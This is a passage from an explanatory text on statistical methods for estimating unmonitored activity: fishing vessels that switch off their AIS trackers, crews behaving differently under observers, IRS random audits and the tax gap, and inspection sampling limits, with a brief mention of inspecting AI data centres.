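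Raynor's data cannot rule out that unprotected coastal waters have more vessels simply because they are better fishing grounds. Raynor acknowledges in the GIJN article that the team can't tell whether the bans work because of enforcement or because of where governments put them, and co-author Sara Orofino calls for more research on this. Another co-author, Enric Sala, says in the press release that the level of protection determines how much risk fishing companies will take, but the density figures alone do not support such a strong causal claim.

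Comparing vessel density in the same place before and after a ban, and with similar waters that have no ban, would help show whether bans displace fishing. Raynor's team has the dates of the bans, but radar data cover the earlier period only for bans that began after the satellite record did. The result would also matter for policy. *New technology shows how illegal fishing has impacted oceans across the world* (Sommer, 2025) quotes Raynor calling poaching "surprisingly rare" and Seguin calling most protection "false protection". If bans displace fishing, Raynor's optimism is justified and governments should extend them. But if vessels were never there, extending bans to busier grounds could produce far more violations than the present figures suggest.

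### Why untracked vessels add only 28%

Seguin and colleagues also converted detections into fishing hours. Untracked vessels accounted for 67% of their detections, but including them raised estimated fishing effort by only 28%, to an average of four hours per square kilometre per year.

There were about two untracked detections for every tracked one (67 to 33). If each detection represented the same number of fishing hours, adding the untracked vessels would raise effort by about 200%. A rise of only 28% seems to imply that an untracked detection represents about 14% as many hours as a tracked one.

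According to the University of Montpellier article, the researchers compared the number of detections in each protected area with its AIS fishing hours, found a high correlation, and used that relationship to estimate how many hours untracked vessels fished. Neither the article nor the paper's abstract gives the equation or explains why the rise is so small, so the explanations below are inferences.

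Fishing hours may rise more and more slowly as detections increase. Suppose hours are proportional to the number of detections raised to some power $b$. Including untracked vessels triples the detections, which raises hours by 28% if $b$ is about 0.22. The curve could be this flat if detection counts are a noisy measure of how busy an area is, because random noise in a predictor weakens its apparent effect. The Mediterranean model also levels off at high numbers of detections.

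Averaging could produce a small rise even if every detection represents the same hours. The 67% pools all detections, but the four hours per square kilometre may be an average across areas in which a tiny reserve counts as much as a huge one. Take two invented areas in which each detection represents 10 hours of fishing:

| | Size (km²) | Tracked detections | Untracked detections | Tracked hours per km² | All hours per km² |
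|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small area | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Large area | 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | | | | 5.05 | 5.25 |

Two-thirds of the detections are of untracked vessels, and including them triples total fishing from 200 to 600 hours. But average effort per square kilometre rises by only 4%, because the small, fully tracked area largely determines the average.

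It is also possible that untracked vessels do fish much less, for instance because they are smaller and make shorter trips. But the 28% is not evidence of this, because the conversion uses the hours of vessels that broadcast, and no one recorded the hours of the others.

The figure has also changed between versions. An earlier conference abstract by Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025), *The untracked industrial fishing fleet of the world's marine protected areas*, gave a rise of 36%, to 2.36 hours per square kilometre, for 2022 and 2023. The reported figures imply that effort from tracked vessels alone was about 1.7 hours per square kilometre in the abstract and about 3.1 in the published paper. One more year of data alone is unlikely to explain such an increase, so the team probably also changed the set of areas or the method. The University of Montpellier article gives the rise as "at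 least one-third" and the number of areas as more than 3,000.

The ratio of fishing hours per untracked detection to fishing hours per tracked detection plays much the same role here as $d$ did for the invented fleet. If effort is a plain total, a ratio of 0.5 would mean a rise of about 100%, but the radar detections are equally consistent with a rise of 28% or 200%. Private tracking data or loggers could show which figure is closest.

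## Estimating activity while a tracker is switched off

Analysts have more evidence about a vessel that normally broadcasts than about one that never does. Its track shows where the signal stopped and resumed and how the vessel behaves the rest of the year, and the length of the gap limits how much activity can be missing.

Because of this limit, gaps matter much less for world totals than vessels without AIS. Suppose a fleet fishes for 40% of the time it is tracked, and gaps hide 6% of its time at sea. The true share of time at sea spent fishing is then between 37.6%, if the vessels never fished during gaps, and 43.6%, if they fished throughout them. If gaps hid 75% of the time at sea, the range would be 10% to 85%. Gaps can still distort a local map badly if crews switch off their trackers mainly in a few places.

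### Separating deliberate gaps from poor reception

For their 2022 study, Welch and colleagues searched three years of AIS data, from 2017 to 2019, for gaps that crews had probably caused on purpose. They counted a gap only if it met four conditions, most of which Global Fishing Watch's *Gaps* explains:

- It lasted at least 12 hours. The number of satellites overhead changes a lot from hour to hour, so shorter silences are common even when the device is working.
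- It began more than 50 nautical miles (93 kilometres) from shore. Closer in, signals collide in crowded water, and a vessel may sail out of range of a land station into an area that satellites cover badly.
- It began where satellites usually receive more than 10 positions a day from each vessel.
- Satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the previous 12 hours, so its device had been coming through clearly.

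The researchers chose the last condition by testing alternatives on labelled gaps from exactEarth, a satellite company whose data they had kept for validation. In this test, 86% of the gaps that the rule classed as deliberate really were, and the rule wrongly flagged 3.7% of the gaps that weren't deliberate.

They preferred to miss deliberate gaps rather than accuse crews wrongly, and the rule seems to miss a lot. Its overall score of 0.739 combines precision $P$, the 86%, with recall $R$, the share of deliberate gaps that the rule finds:

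$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}.$$

Solving for $R$ gives about 0.47, so the rule found roughly half of the deliberate gaps in the test. The figures imply that about a third of the test gaps were deliberate. In a sea where only a tenth of gaps were deliberate, fewer than 60% of the rule's flags would be correct.

Ford and colleagues estimate the probability $p$ that receivers pick up a vessel in a given hour, based on its location and the day, instead of using a fixed threshold for reception. They score a silence of $L$ hours as $p(1-p)^L$. A 12-hour silence scores about 0.0001 where $p$ is 0.5, but 0.028 where $p$ is 0.1 and silences are common. They then divide by the vessel's own average score, so that a faulty device doesn't look suspicious every time it fails. However, a crew that switches off every week makes long gaps look normal for its vessel. Ford and colleagues also acknowledge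 that if every vessel in an area switched off, the model might treat silence there as normal.

Fixed thresholds become outdated. Global Fishing Watch still applies the four conditions with reception estimates for 2017 to 2019, although reception has improved since, according to its *Data Caveats*. Vessels now reach 14 positions more easily, so the number of suspected switch-offs can rise even if crews behave as before. The data also omit any switch-off that lasts only 11 hours or happens only 40 nautical miles from shore. The distance limit excludes most marine protected areas, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*.

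### Who switches off, and where

Welch and colleagues found 55,368 suspected switch-offs. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in the waters they studied had at least one. These gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea, or up to 4.9 million hours. The lower figure limits gaps to two weeks, so at least half of the hidden time is in longer gaps, which are the hardest to fill. The hidden hours include travel and transfers of catch as well as fishing.

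| | Suspected switch-offs | Share of time at sea hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of vessel** | | |
| Drifting longliners | 18,641 | 2.0–4.6% |
| Squid jiggers | 16,021 | 5.0–7.2% |
| Tuna purse seiners | 8,620 | 10.7–20.6% |
| Trawlers | 7,913 | 3.5–5.0% |
| **Flag** | | |
| China | 15,624 | 3.0–5.4% |
| Taiwan | 12,867 | 3.8–6.3% |
| Spain | 4,100 | 6.5–13.8% |
| United States | 3,543 | 4.7–8.3% |

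Vessels flagged to China have the most hidden hours, but a smaller share of their time at sea is hidden than for vessels under the other three flags. The waters next to Argentina's national zone account for 16% of all hidden hours, the northwest Pacific for 13%, the waters off West Africa for 8% and those off Alaska for 3%.

To find out what these places have in common, the researchers compared grid squares where at least one vessel had switched off its tracker with squares where vessels fished but none had. They used boosted regression trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Of eight predictors, the most important overall was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships that loiter at sea to collect catches, with 49% of the total importance. For longliners, the most important predictor was distance from shore. Their switch-offs peaked around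 200 nautical miles out, where most countries' exclusive economic zones end and the coastal state no longer controls fishing. For trawlers, the most important was chlorophyll (50%), a sign of productive water. For tuna purse seiners, it was piracy (22%), followed closely by chlorophyll (20%).

These results show where vessels switch off their trackers, but it is harder to infer why. A square counts as a switch-off square if one vessel went silent there once in three years, which is more likely in a busy square whatever the reason. The eight predictors do not include the amount of fishing, and cargo ships gather where many vessels fish, so some of the cargo ships' apparent influence may reflect traffic. For borders, the researchers did compare switch-offs with fishing activity, and found switch-offs twice as likely in and around zones that two countries both claim. They also found that more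 than half of the squid jiggers' switch-offs happened close enough to a loitering cargo ship for a transfer.

Individual cases can show more clearly what a vessel did during a gap. The crew of the *Oyang 77* switched off its tracker nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught the vessel and the authorities charged it with fishing illegally inside the zone. Another crew switched off their vessel's AIS but left a beacon running on the fishing gear, and the beacon's track showed a meeting with a refrigerated cargo ship. The vessel's flag state confirmed that the two ships had transferred catch, which both were authorised to do.

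### Straight lines in the northeast Pacific

The simplest way to fill a gap is to assume that the vessel sailed in a straight line at a steady speed. If the signal stopped at position $a$ at time $t_a$ and returned at position $b$ at time $t_b$, the estimated position at time $t$ is

$$z(t)=a+\frac{t-t_a}{t_b-t_a}\,(b-a).$$

Welch and colleagues used this method in their 2024 study of the northeast Pacific for all gaps longer than 12 hours, whatever the cause. They divided the sea into one-degree squares, up to 111 kilometres on a side, and assigned the hours of each gap to the squares along the line. Small detours have little effect on the estimates because the squares are so large. Citing their earlier work, the researchers say that almost all activity in gaps shorter than a week, and 80% of activity in gaps of one to two weeks, lies within one degree of the line. However, nobody observed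 the hidden vessels, so these percentages may not hold for crews that switched off their trackers to go somewhere else. The researchers left gaps longer than two weeks off their maps and included them only in their upper estimates.

The study measures overlap between vessels and predators, and doesn't estimate whether a vessel fished during a gap. For each square, it multiplies the time vessels spent there by how well the square suits a given predator, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The habitat scores come from models of tagged animals of 14 species, including sharks, tunas, whales and leatherback turtles.

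Gaps accounted for 8–24% of the total overlap, and up to 36% for albacore and bluefin tuna. The paper also calls the 8–24% an increase in overlap, but its formula divides the hidden overlap by the total. If 24% of the total was hidden, the total is 32% larger than the visible overlap ($0.24/0.76$).

Gaps in tracking hid 6–19% of vessel activity and a larger share of the overlap between vessels and these animals. If both percentages are shares of a total, the squares along the filled-in lines suited the animals about a third better than the squares where vessels were tracked. Scaling up the visible overlap in proportion to the missing hours would therefore have underestimated the total overlap.

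The researchers also compared overlap during deliberate gaps with the catches of blue and mako sharks reported by countries other than the United States. The two mostly rose and fell together, but seven large squares had high overlap and low reported catches. The researchers used lines fitted to the data to estimate that between 30,000 and 48,000 sharks went unreported there. Switched-off trackers may have little to do with this, because Mexican vessels accounted for 90% of the overlap in those squares, and Mexico, which hasn't reported longline shark catches by location since the 1980s, reported four sharks. China's estimated shortfall is only 1,000 to 2,600 sharks. The researchers think the estimates are probably too high, because crews also switch off trackers while travelling or transferring catch.

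### Trawlers in the Black Sea

Gaps near the coast are harder to interpret. In *Environmental and behavioral drivers of Automatic Identification System gaps of Turkish trawlers*, Yildiz, Cömert and colleagues (2025) studied gaps from 2022 for 86 bottom trawlers and 50 pelagic trawlers, which tow their nets above the seabed. They found 1,897 gaps longer than 30 minutes for the bottom trawlers and 1,270 for the pelagic ones, excluding gaps close to a port.

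The researchers' model predicted whether a tracking gap would occur with 80% accuracy for bottom trawlers but only 62% for pelagic trawlers, where guessing would score about 50%. Chlorophyll was a leading predictor for both. The researchers suggest that crews may be hiding good fishing grounds from competitors or trawling in coastal zones where it is forbidden.

The data can't separate these motives from each other or from poor reception. The bottom trawlers' gaps cluster near the northern entrance to the Istanbul Strait, where heavy shipping can also drown out signals. The dataset contains no merchant ships, so it can't be used to measure this effect. Fishers told the researchers in informal conversations that they switch off their trackers to avoid competition. If so, gaps should be more common when other fishing vessels are nearby, but nearby activity was the weakest predictor of gaps.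 In Turkey, the Class B devices that many smaller vessels use don't display other fishing vessels' signals, although a rival could look up positions online.

The evidence on forbidden zones is weak too. Yildiz and colleagues report that gaps there lasted longer than gaps in general, but they place each gap midway between its start and end positions. They also observed that many crews switch off their trackers as they approach the fishing grounds and switch them on again only when they return to port. A trawler that switches off its tracker 40 kilometres offshore and reappears at the harbour entrance would be placed 20 kilometres out, possibly in a zone it only crossed. The model also uses the depth and chlorophyll at this midpoint. Global Fishing Watch uses a similar average position to assign gaps to national waters and protected areas, and warns that the actual track may lie elsewhere.

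Turkish fishing vessels over 12 metres must also carry a government tracker that reports every ten minutes. The researchers recommend using its data, which are not public. The data would show whether a vessel had entered a forbidden zone during a gap in its AIS signal, which is probably more useful to an inspector than knowing why the signal stopped.

### Everywhere the vessel could have gone

A more cautious method considers every place within reach. If a gap lasts $T$ hours and the vessel's top speed is $v$, it can have visited a place $z$ only if

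$$|z-a|+|b-z|\le vT .$$

These places form an ellipse around $a$ and $b$. To find where the vessel could have fished for $k$ hours, an analyst replaces $T$ with $T-k$. The method needs only a correct top speed and two correct positions, and it can prove that a vessel did not reach a closed area.

However, the ellipse grows quickly as the gap lengthens. A vessel with a top speed of 10 knots that disappears and reappears in the same spot could have gone 111 kilometres away and back in 12 hours, 222 kilometres in a day and more than 3,000 in two weeks. Straight-line interpolation would place it at that spot for the whole gap.

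Analysts can narrow the area by giving more weight to places where similar vessels usually go, as Kroodsma and colleagues did to match vessels with radar detections. Welch and colleagues (2022) compared straight lines with a method that spreads the hidden time over a grid of probabilities. The results were similar for gaps shorter than two weeks and diverged for longer ones. Similar results don't confirm where the vessels were, because neither method had data from inside the gaps.

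### When usual behaviour is a poor guide

Neither method estimates how much a vessel fished during a gap. Analysts can estimate this from the vessel's usual behaviour, for example by multiplying the length of the gap by the share of time the vessel normally spends fishing. Ferra, Tassetti and colleagues (2020) took a related approach to bottom trawlers in the Mediterranean in *Using AIS to Attempt a Quantitative Evaluation of Unobserved Trawling Activity*. They examined the gaps' duration and distance from harbour, then counted some gaps as fishing to revise the estimate of fishing effort.

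*Estimating hidden fishing activity hotspots from vessel transmitted data* (Coro, Sana and colleagues, 2023) maps potential unreported trawling in the Adriatic, using 2019 records from about 1,600 vessels. The hot spots were mainly along the Italian coast and in some forbidden and protected areas. The researchers report that the trawling patterns they found agree with Global Fishing Watch's map, but that map leaves out fishing during gaps in transmission, so the agreement is little evidence that the estimates of hidden fishing are accurate.

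A vessel's usual behaviour is a reasonable guide to its activity during a gap when reception fails, but it can be badly wrong when the crew switches the tracker off to do something unusual. Suppose a trawler fishes for 40% of the time it is tracked, always in waters open to fishing. In one year it has 20 gaps of 24 hours, each starting and ending at the same spot, three hours' sailing from a closed area. During 15 of the gaps, it fishes in the closed area for 17 hours each time. During the other five, it meets a cargo ship and doesn't fish.

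| | Hours of fishing during gaps | Hours in the closed area |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | no estimate | 0 |
| Reachable area | 0–480 | 0–360 |
| Usual behaviour | 192 | 0 |
| Truth | 255 | 255 |

An estimate based on the trawler's usual behaviour gives a total that is only a quarter too low, but it places all the fishing in open waters. If the trawler had met cargo ships during all 20 gaps, the true total would be zero, but the estimate would still be 192 hours. Another year of tracking would not correct either error. A few radar images taken during the gaps could help, especially if they repeatedly showed a vessel of the right length in the closed area with no matching tracker signal.

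## Estimating hidden behaviour from inspections and random audits

Analysts who rely on trackers and satellites can use only what those systems record, but an authority that can board vessels or demand accounts can choose which cases to examine. If it chooses at random, analysts do not have to model why the other cases went unexamined.

Statisticians call this design-based inference, because its validity comes from how the authority drew the sample and not from assumptions about the population. Suppose the authority picks $n$ of $N$ units at random. Every unit then has the same chance of selection, $n/N$, whatever it has been doing, so data on the rest are missing completely at random. If the sampled units have mean activity $\bar y$ and standard deviation $s$, the estimated total and its standard error are

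$$\hat T=N\bar y,\qquad \operatorname{SE}(\hat T)=N\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{1-\frac nN}.$$

For the 50 position loggers in the invented fleet, the standard error is about 38,000 hours, or 8.4% of the untracked vessels' estimated total. Fleet size has little effect on this percentage, which would be 8.7% for 50 loggers in a fleet a hundred times larger. An authority can also sample some groups more heavily, as long as it weights the results to account for this.

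The formula assumes that the recorded $y$ is what the unit would have done without an inspection. This assumption fails if people behave differently while someone is watching or if the inspector misses part of what they did, and a larger sample does not correct either error.

### Crews that fish differently when watched

Many fisheries put observers on some trips to record what the crew catches and what it throws back. Curtis (2010), in *Probing past precision*, warns that a fleet with few observed trips may be able to afford to change how it fishes on them, to avoid catches that would draw attention from managers or environmental groups. The lost catch grows with the share of trips observed. A crew that gives up 10% of its catch whenever an observer is aboard loses 0.5% of its annual catch if observers join one trip in 20, but 5% if they join every second trip.

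A hypothetical fleet makes 1,000 trips a year, with observers on 50 chosen at random. Crews discard an average of 2 tonnes on ordinary trips and 1.4 tonnes on observed ones. Scaling up the observed trips gives an estimate of 1,400 tonnes, but the true total is 1,970. If discards on observed trips have a standard deviation of 1 tonne, the 95% interval is about 1,130 to 1,670 tonnes, which excludes the true total.

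Managers can look for such a change by comparing observed and unobserved trips on quantities known for every trip, such as landings, trip length and location. If observed trips land 8 tonnes on average and the others land 10, with a standard deviation of 4, the difference is more than three standard errors. A lottery chose which trips were observed, so the observer's presence is the likely explanation. But the comparison doesn't show how much discarding changed, because nobody recorded discards on the unobserved trips. This test would also miss a change if crews discarded less under observation but landed the same amount.

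Comparing landings from observed and unobserved trips is harder to interpret when observers don't board at random. In *Shark discards in selective and mixed-species pelagic longline fisheries*, placement depended on opportunity and on which vessels had space. The researchers tried to cover all areas and seasons, and when they added a vessel in 2018, they confirmed with the fishing company and against their 2015 data that it fished in the usual way for its group. Even so, vessels without a spare bunk could not be selected, and these may be smaller and fish differently. A difference in landings could then reflect the choice of vessels as easily as the crews' behaviour.

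Cameras may reduce the problem. They can film almost continuously on every trip, and reviewers can then watch a random sample of the footage. Since the crew doesn't know which trips the reviewers will watch, it can't fish carefully on only those trips. Full coverage also helps with rare events, which a partial sample can easily miss, as *Employing an innovative underwater camera to improve electronic monitoring* notes. If one trip in 500 catches a turtle, 50 observed trips have a 90% chance of recording none. But crews can discard fish out of view. They may also fish more carefully on every trip because the cameras are there, in which case the estimate would be right for the fleet with cameras but would not describe how it fished before.

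Tax audits are less exposed to this, because the examiner checks a return that the taxpayer has already filed. But Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) report that audited people often declare more income in the following years, and that audits also deter evasion by people who are not audited. A tax agency that audited the same people every year would therefore learn less and less about everyone else.

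### What tax examiners miss

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random audits to estimate the tax gap, which is the tax owed minus the tax paid voluntarily and on time. According to its *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*, the agency has drawn a stratified random sample of about 14,000 individual returns a year since tax year 2006. Staff compare each return with reports from employers, banks and other third parties. If a simple return matches these reports, they accept it without contacting the taxpayer. They settle minor questions by post or telephone, and send the remaining returns to examiners for face-to-face audits.

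Even thorough audits miss income. In a 1976 study, examiners worked without third-party documents, and the IRS later compared their findings with those documents. For every dollar of documented income the examiners found, they missed another $2.28. The IRS then began to multiply income found without documents by 3.28. This assumes that examiners find the same share of cash takings, which no third party reports, as they found of documented income.

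Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, estimated the missing income from the audits themselves, by comparing examiners. If two examiners audit similar returns and one finds twice as much, the other must be missing something. His method, detection-controlled estimation, uses one equation for the amount evaded on return $i$ and another for the share of it that the examiner detects:

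$$E_i=\max(0,\;x_i\beta+\varepsilon_i),\qquad D_i=\min\{1,\;\max(0,\;w_i\gamma+u_i)\}.$$

Here $x_i$ contains characteristics of the taxpayer, such as income, tax rate and whether the person runs a business, while $w_i$ contains the examiner's identity and grade and the number of extra forms in the return. Both errors are normally distributed, and the basic model treats them as independent of each other.

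The audit record shows only the product $E_iD_i$. An examiner who reports $1,000 of evasion may have found all of it or half of $2,000, and a return with no recorded evasion may be honest or contain evasion that the examiner missed. The method adds up the probabilities of all these cases and finds the coefficients that make the full set of audit results most probable.

Feinstein applied the method to 2,267 tax returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985. In each year, he estimated a separate detection rate for each of the 43 examiners with at least 15 cases. The average examiner detected about half of the evasion, so detected amounts had to be multiplied by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985. For individuals who filed returns for 1982, the method gave a tax gap of $47.0 billion, against $46.2 billion from the IRS's older multipliers. Feinstein regards the agreement as good support for both methods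 because they are so different. The agreement is encouraging, but his margin of error was ±$7.8 billion, so such a close match was partly luck.

### Why the absolute detection rate is hard to establish

Comparing examiners gives much better estimates of relative detection rates than of absolute ones. In a simple example, examiners A and B audit equal numbers of comparable returns. A finds $1,000 per return and B finds $500, an average of $750.

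| If A detects | B detects | True evasion per return | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | $1,000 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 40% | $1,250 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 25% | $2,000 | 2.67 |

All three rows fit the findings equally well. If A never reports evasion that didn't happen, the multiplier is at least 1.33, but the averages set no upper limit. Feinstein's model produces a single answer by assuming the shapes of the two equations, which in effect sets how good the best examiners are. The estimate for the best examiners ranged from about 75% to over 90% across versions of the model. He suggests giving a set of reference cases to examiners already known to be outstanding, which would help fix the absolute level.

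The comparison also depends on how returns are assigned to examiners, which may not be random even when the returns are selected at random. If managers give the most suspicious returns to their best examiners, the difference between A and B is partly a difference between taxpayers. The model adjusts for taxpayers' recorded characteristics, so it relies on much the same assumption as the adjustments for vessel size.

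Some of Feinstein's results show how uncertain the level is. His model estimated a lower detection rate for overstated deductions than for hidden income, although deductions usually leave a paper trail. If examiners catch every overstated deduction, his multiplier for 1985 rises from 1.96 to 2.77. He also describes the margins of 0.42 and 0.49 around his main multipliers as 90% confidence intervals in one place and as standard errors in another. If they are standard errors, the 90% interval for 1982 runs from about 1.25 to 2.63.

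### The official tax gap

The IRS first used detection-controlled estimation for tax year 2001. The version for 2014 to 2016 also models the examiner's experience and separately estimates how likely misreporting is and how large it is when it occurs. The IRS then randomly assigns undetected income to returns according to the estimated probabilities. It does this ten times, calculates the missing tax each time and averages the results.

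The adjustment nearly doubles the estimate for individual income tax underreporting, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Almost all of the increase comes from income, as the IRS's own breakdown shows (the last two rows before the total are sums and differences of its rounded figures):

| Source of missing tax, 2014–2016 | Found by examiners ($ billion) | After adjustment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
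| Wages, salaries and tips | 3 | 7 |
| Sole proprietors outside farming | 34 | 80 |
| Partnerships, S corporations, estates and trusts | 6 | 25 |
| Capital gains | 4 | 18 |
| All income, including the above | 70 | 191 |
| Deductions, credits and other items | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 145 | 278 |

For partnerships and similar entities, about three-quarters of the estimated missing tax is tax that no examiner found. The adjustment is also most likely to fail on these returns, because it estimates undetected income from what better examiners find. If even the best examiners can't trace money through an offshore company, their results look much like everyone else's, and the model has no basis for estimating the missing amount. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* concludes that individual random audits from 2006 to 2013 missed most sophisticated evasion through offshore intermediaries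 and pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. Estimates based only on those audits therefore understate evasion by the richest taxpayers.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised the method for other reasons. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) found that the IRS had not analysed what causes the undetected noncompliance, even though the adjustment adds $133 billion. The IRS also doesn't publish standard errors for the tax gap, because its components come from different methods whose errors are hard to combine. GAO recommended research into the causes, and the IRS agreed. Without that research, it is hard to tell whether a change in the adjustment reflects a change in taxpayers, examiners or the model.

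Audit results are also harder to interpret when people don't respond, and the government handles these cases in two ways. Examiners usually disallow the whole earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, if the taxpayer never responds. When the government estimates the tax gap, it takes that result as correct. For its separate estimate of improper payments, it assumes that people who don't respond are as compliant as similar people who do, an assumption called ignorable missingness. Some people who don't respond were probably entitled to the credit, but perhaps a smaller share than among people who responded. Choosing whom to audit at random doesn't show which approach is closer to the truth.

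The latest official figures are projections for tax year 2022. They put the gross gap at $696 billion, about 15% of all tax owed. After late payments and enforcement, $606 billion remains. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, gives the breakdown:

- $539 billion from underreporting on returns filed on time;
- $94 billion from tax reported but not paid on time;
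- $63 billion from people who did not file on time.

The IRS tax gap update due in late 2025 had not appeared by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

These projections provide little evidence about recent changes in honesty. They apply compliance rates from the 2014–2016 audits to a newer tax base, which assumes that those rates still hold. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* reports that the gross gap fell from $708 billion in 2021 to $696 billion in 2022. Better reporting could hardly have caused the fall, since the method holds reporting rates roughly constant. The previous year's projections had put the 2021 gap at $688 billion, so the $20 billion revision was larger than the $12 billion fall.

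GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that the federal government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud, or roughly 2% to 6% of tax owed. The estimate covers only wilful misrepresentation, whereas the tax gap also includes honest mistakes. It is based partly on a simulation of undetected fraud within the tax gap, so it isn't an independent check on the IRS's adjustment.

### No violations in 300 inspections

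Detection matters just as much when inspectors find nothing. Suppose an authority inspects 300 sites, drawn at random from a list of 10,000, and finds no violations. If a share $p$ of the listed sites were in violation and inspectors caught every case, the chance of this result would be about $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes the chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%.$$

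For a large number of inspections $n$, the limit is approximately $3/n$. A limit of 1% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a sample this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability would also depend on what the authority believed beforehand. On a list of 10,000 sites, a 1% rate would still mean about 100 violations.

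If inspectors catch only a share $q$ of violations, an inspection finds one with probability $pq$, and the limit becomes approximately

$$p\approx\frac{3}{nq}.$$

With $q=0.5$, the limit doubles to about 2%, or 200 sites. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, it rises to 10%. The 300 clean inspections can't be used to estimate $q$, because inspectors' detection rates can't be compared when none of them found a violation. The authority needs other evidence, such as inspections of sites where it has planted a violation. Sending a second inspector to each site would raise detection from 50% to 75% and lower the limit to 1.3%, but only if the two inspectors miss violations independently. They might not, since a well-hidden basement could be missed by both.

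An upper limit on the violation rate is also of little use when a single violation would be serious, as it might be in inspections of AI data centres. If exactly one of the 10,000 sites is in violation, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of leaving it out. An authority would have to inspect 9,500 sites to have a 95% chance of finding it, even if inspections never missed a violation. If each inspection has only a 50% chance of detecting the violation, inspecting every site once gives a 50% chance of finding it.

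### Sites missing from the list

Neither the 1% limit nor the 2% limit covers sites that aren't on the list. A site outside it has no chance of selection, so no number of clean inspections says anything about it. Let the list contain $N$ sites with violation rate $p$, and let $U$ unlisted sites have violation rate $p_U$. The number of violations is

$$V=Np+Up_U.$$

Inspections put an upper bound only on $Np$, the number of listed sites in violation. If that bound is 100, but another 500 sites are missing from the list and all are in violation, the total could be as high as 600, or 5.7% of all 10,500 sites. Sites with something to hide have the most reason to stay off the list, so $p_U$ may well be much higher than $p$. To put an upper bound on $U$, the authority needs a source that doesn't depend on registration, just as radar detects ships without relying on AIS.

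The tax estimates have the same weakness. The IRS samples filed returns, which leaves out people who filed none, so it estimates their missing tax from other data. GAO reports that the IRS has found no reliable way to estimate the tax owed by corporations that don't file. The IRS also deliberately leaves out tax on illegal income. The published tax gap therefore omits some of the activity that people have most reason to conceal.

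### Random audits and audits on suspicion

Authorities mostly inspect where they expect to find violations. This is sensible for stopping violations, but it makes the results unreliable for estimating the total. Suppose 100 of 10,000 listed sites are in violation, and a risk score flags 500 sites, of which 60 are in violation. Inspecting 300 of the flagged sites would find about 36 violations, or 12%. Applying that rate to the whole list would give 1,200 violations, 12 times the true number. A random sample of 300 from the whole list would find only about three violations, but the estimate based on it would be correct on average.

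The authority can also divide its inspections, drawing some at random from the flagged sites and some from the others. The expected results with perfect detection are:

| Where the 300 random inspections go | Violations found | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 3 | 57 |
| 60 flagged sites, 240 others | 8 | 44 |
| 150 flagged sites, 150 others | 19 | 51 |
| 300 flagged sites | 36 | no estimate for the whole list |

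Both divided samples find more violations than a simple random sample and estimate the total more accurately. If the aim is to estimate the total, most inspections should go to unflagged sites, because that group is so large that even a low violation rate adds many cases. If the authority makes all 300 inspections at flagged sites, it can estimate the violation rate among those sites, and it knows that at least 36 violations exist. But it can't tell whether the other 9,500 sites contain 40 violations or 4,000, or whether the risk score works.

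The IRS's research audits use this kind of divided sample. In Feinstein's 1982 data, returns with business income made up 32% of the sample but 11% of the population after weighting, and farm returns made up 25% of the sample but 3.2% of the population. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that random selection provides information about compliant taxpayers and noncompliant ones the agency's detection tools might miss. Random selection also burdens honest people. An earlier programme required documents for every item on a return, and opposition in Congress led the IRS to replace it in 2000.

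Research audits usually examine more of a return than ordinary enforcement audits do, so the amounts they find aren't directly comparable, even for similar taxpayers. The IRS has been testing artificial intelligence to choose returns for its research sample, although GAO found in 2024 that the agency had not finished documenting the models. A model can choose returns without biasing the estimate if every return has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the model excludes returns that look low-risk, the audits can't measure noncompliance among them.

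## Testing an estimate when the truth is unobserved

Analysts can rarely compare an estimate of unmonitored activity with the truth, so they test the method on cases where they know the answer. The main tests, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Test | What success shows |
|---|---|
| Hide some tracked vessels at random and predict their hours | The method works for more vessels like those it learned from |
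| Hide a whole region or fleet | It works for at least one fleet it has never seen |
| Compare the estimate with landings, fuel sales or logbooks | It agrees with evidence that doesn't come from trackers |
| Predict an untracked group's activity, then wait for a rule that makes the group carry trackers | It was right about vessels that were untracked at the time |

### Why random tests flatter a model

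Suppose a coast has ten ports with 30 tracked vessels each. Average hours differ between ports with a standard deviation of 300, because each port has its own fishing grounds and buyers. Within a port, vessels differ from the average with a standard deviation of 100. If an analyst hides 30 vessels at random and predicts each from the others in its port, the typical error is about 100 hours. If the analyst hides a whole port, the best guess is the average of the other nine, and the typical error rises to about 330 hours.

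The contrast is much larger for totals, because errors mostly cancel when vessels are scattered across the ports but not when they come from the same hidden port. The predicted average for 30 vessels is off by about 18 hours when they are scattered and about 320 hours when they share a hidden port.

Nearby observations often resemble each other, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation. Random cross-validation splits observations into training and test sets by chance, so most test observations have close neighbours in the training data. Hiding random hours from each vessel's track is an even easier test, because the training data include what the same vessel did just before and after the hidden hours.

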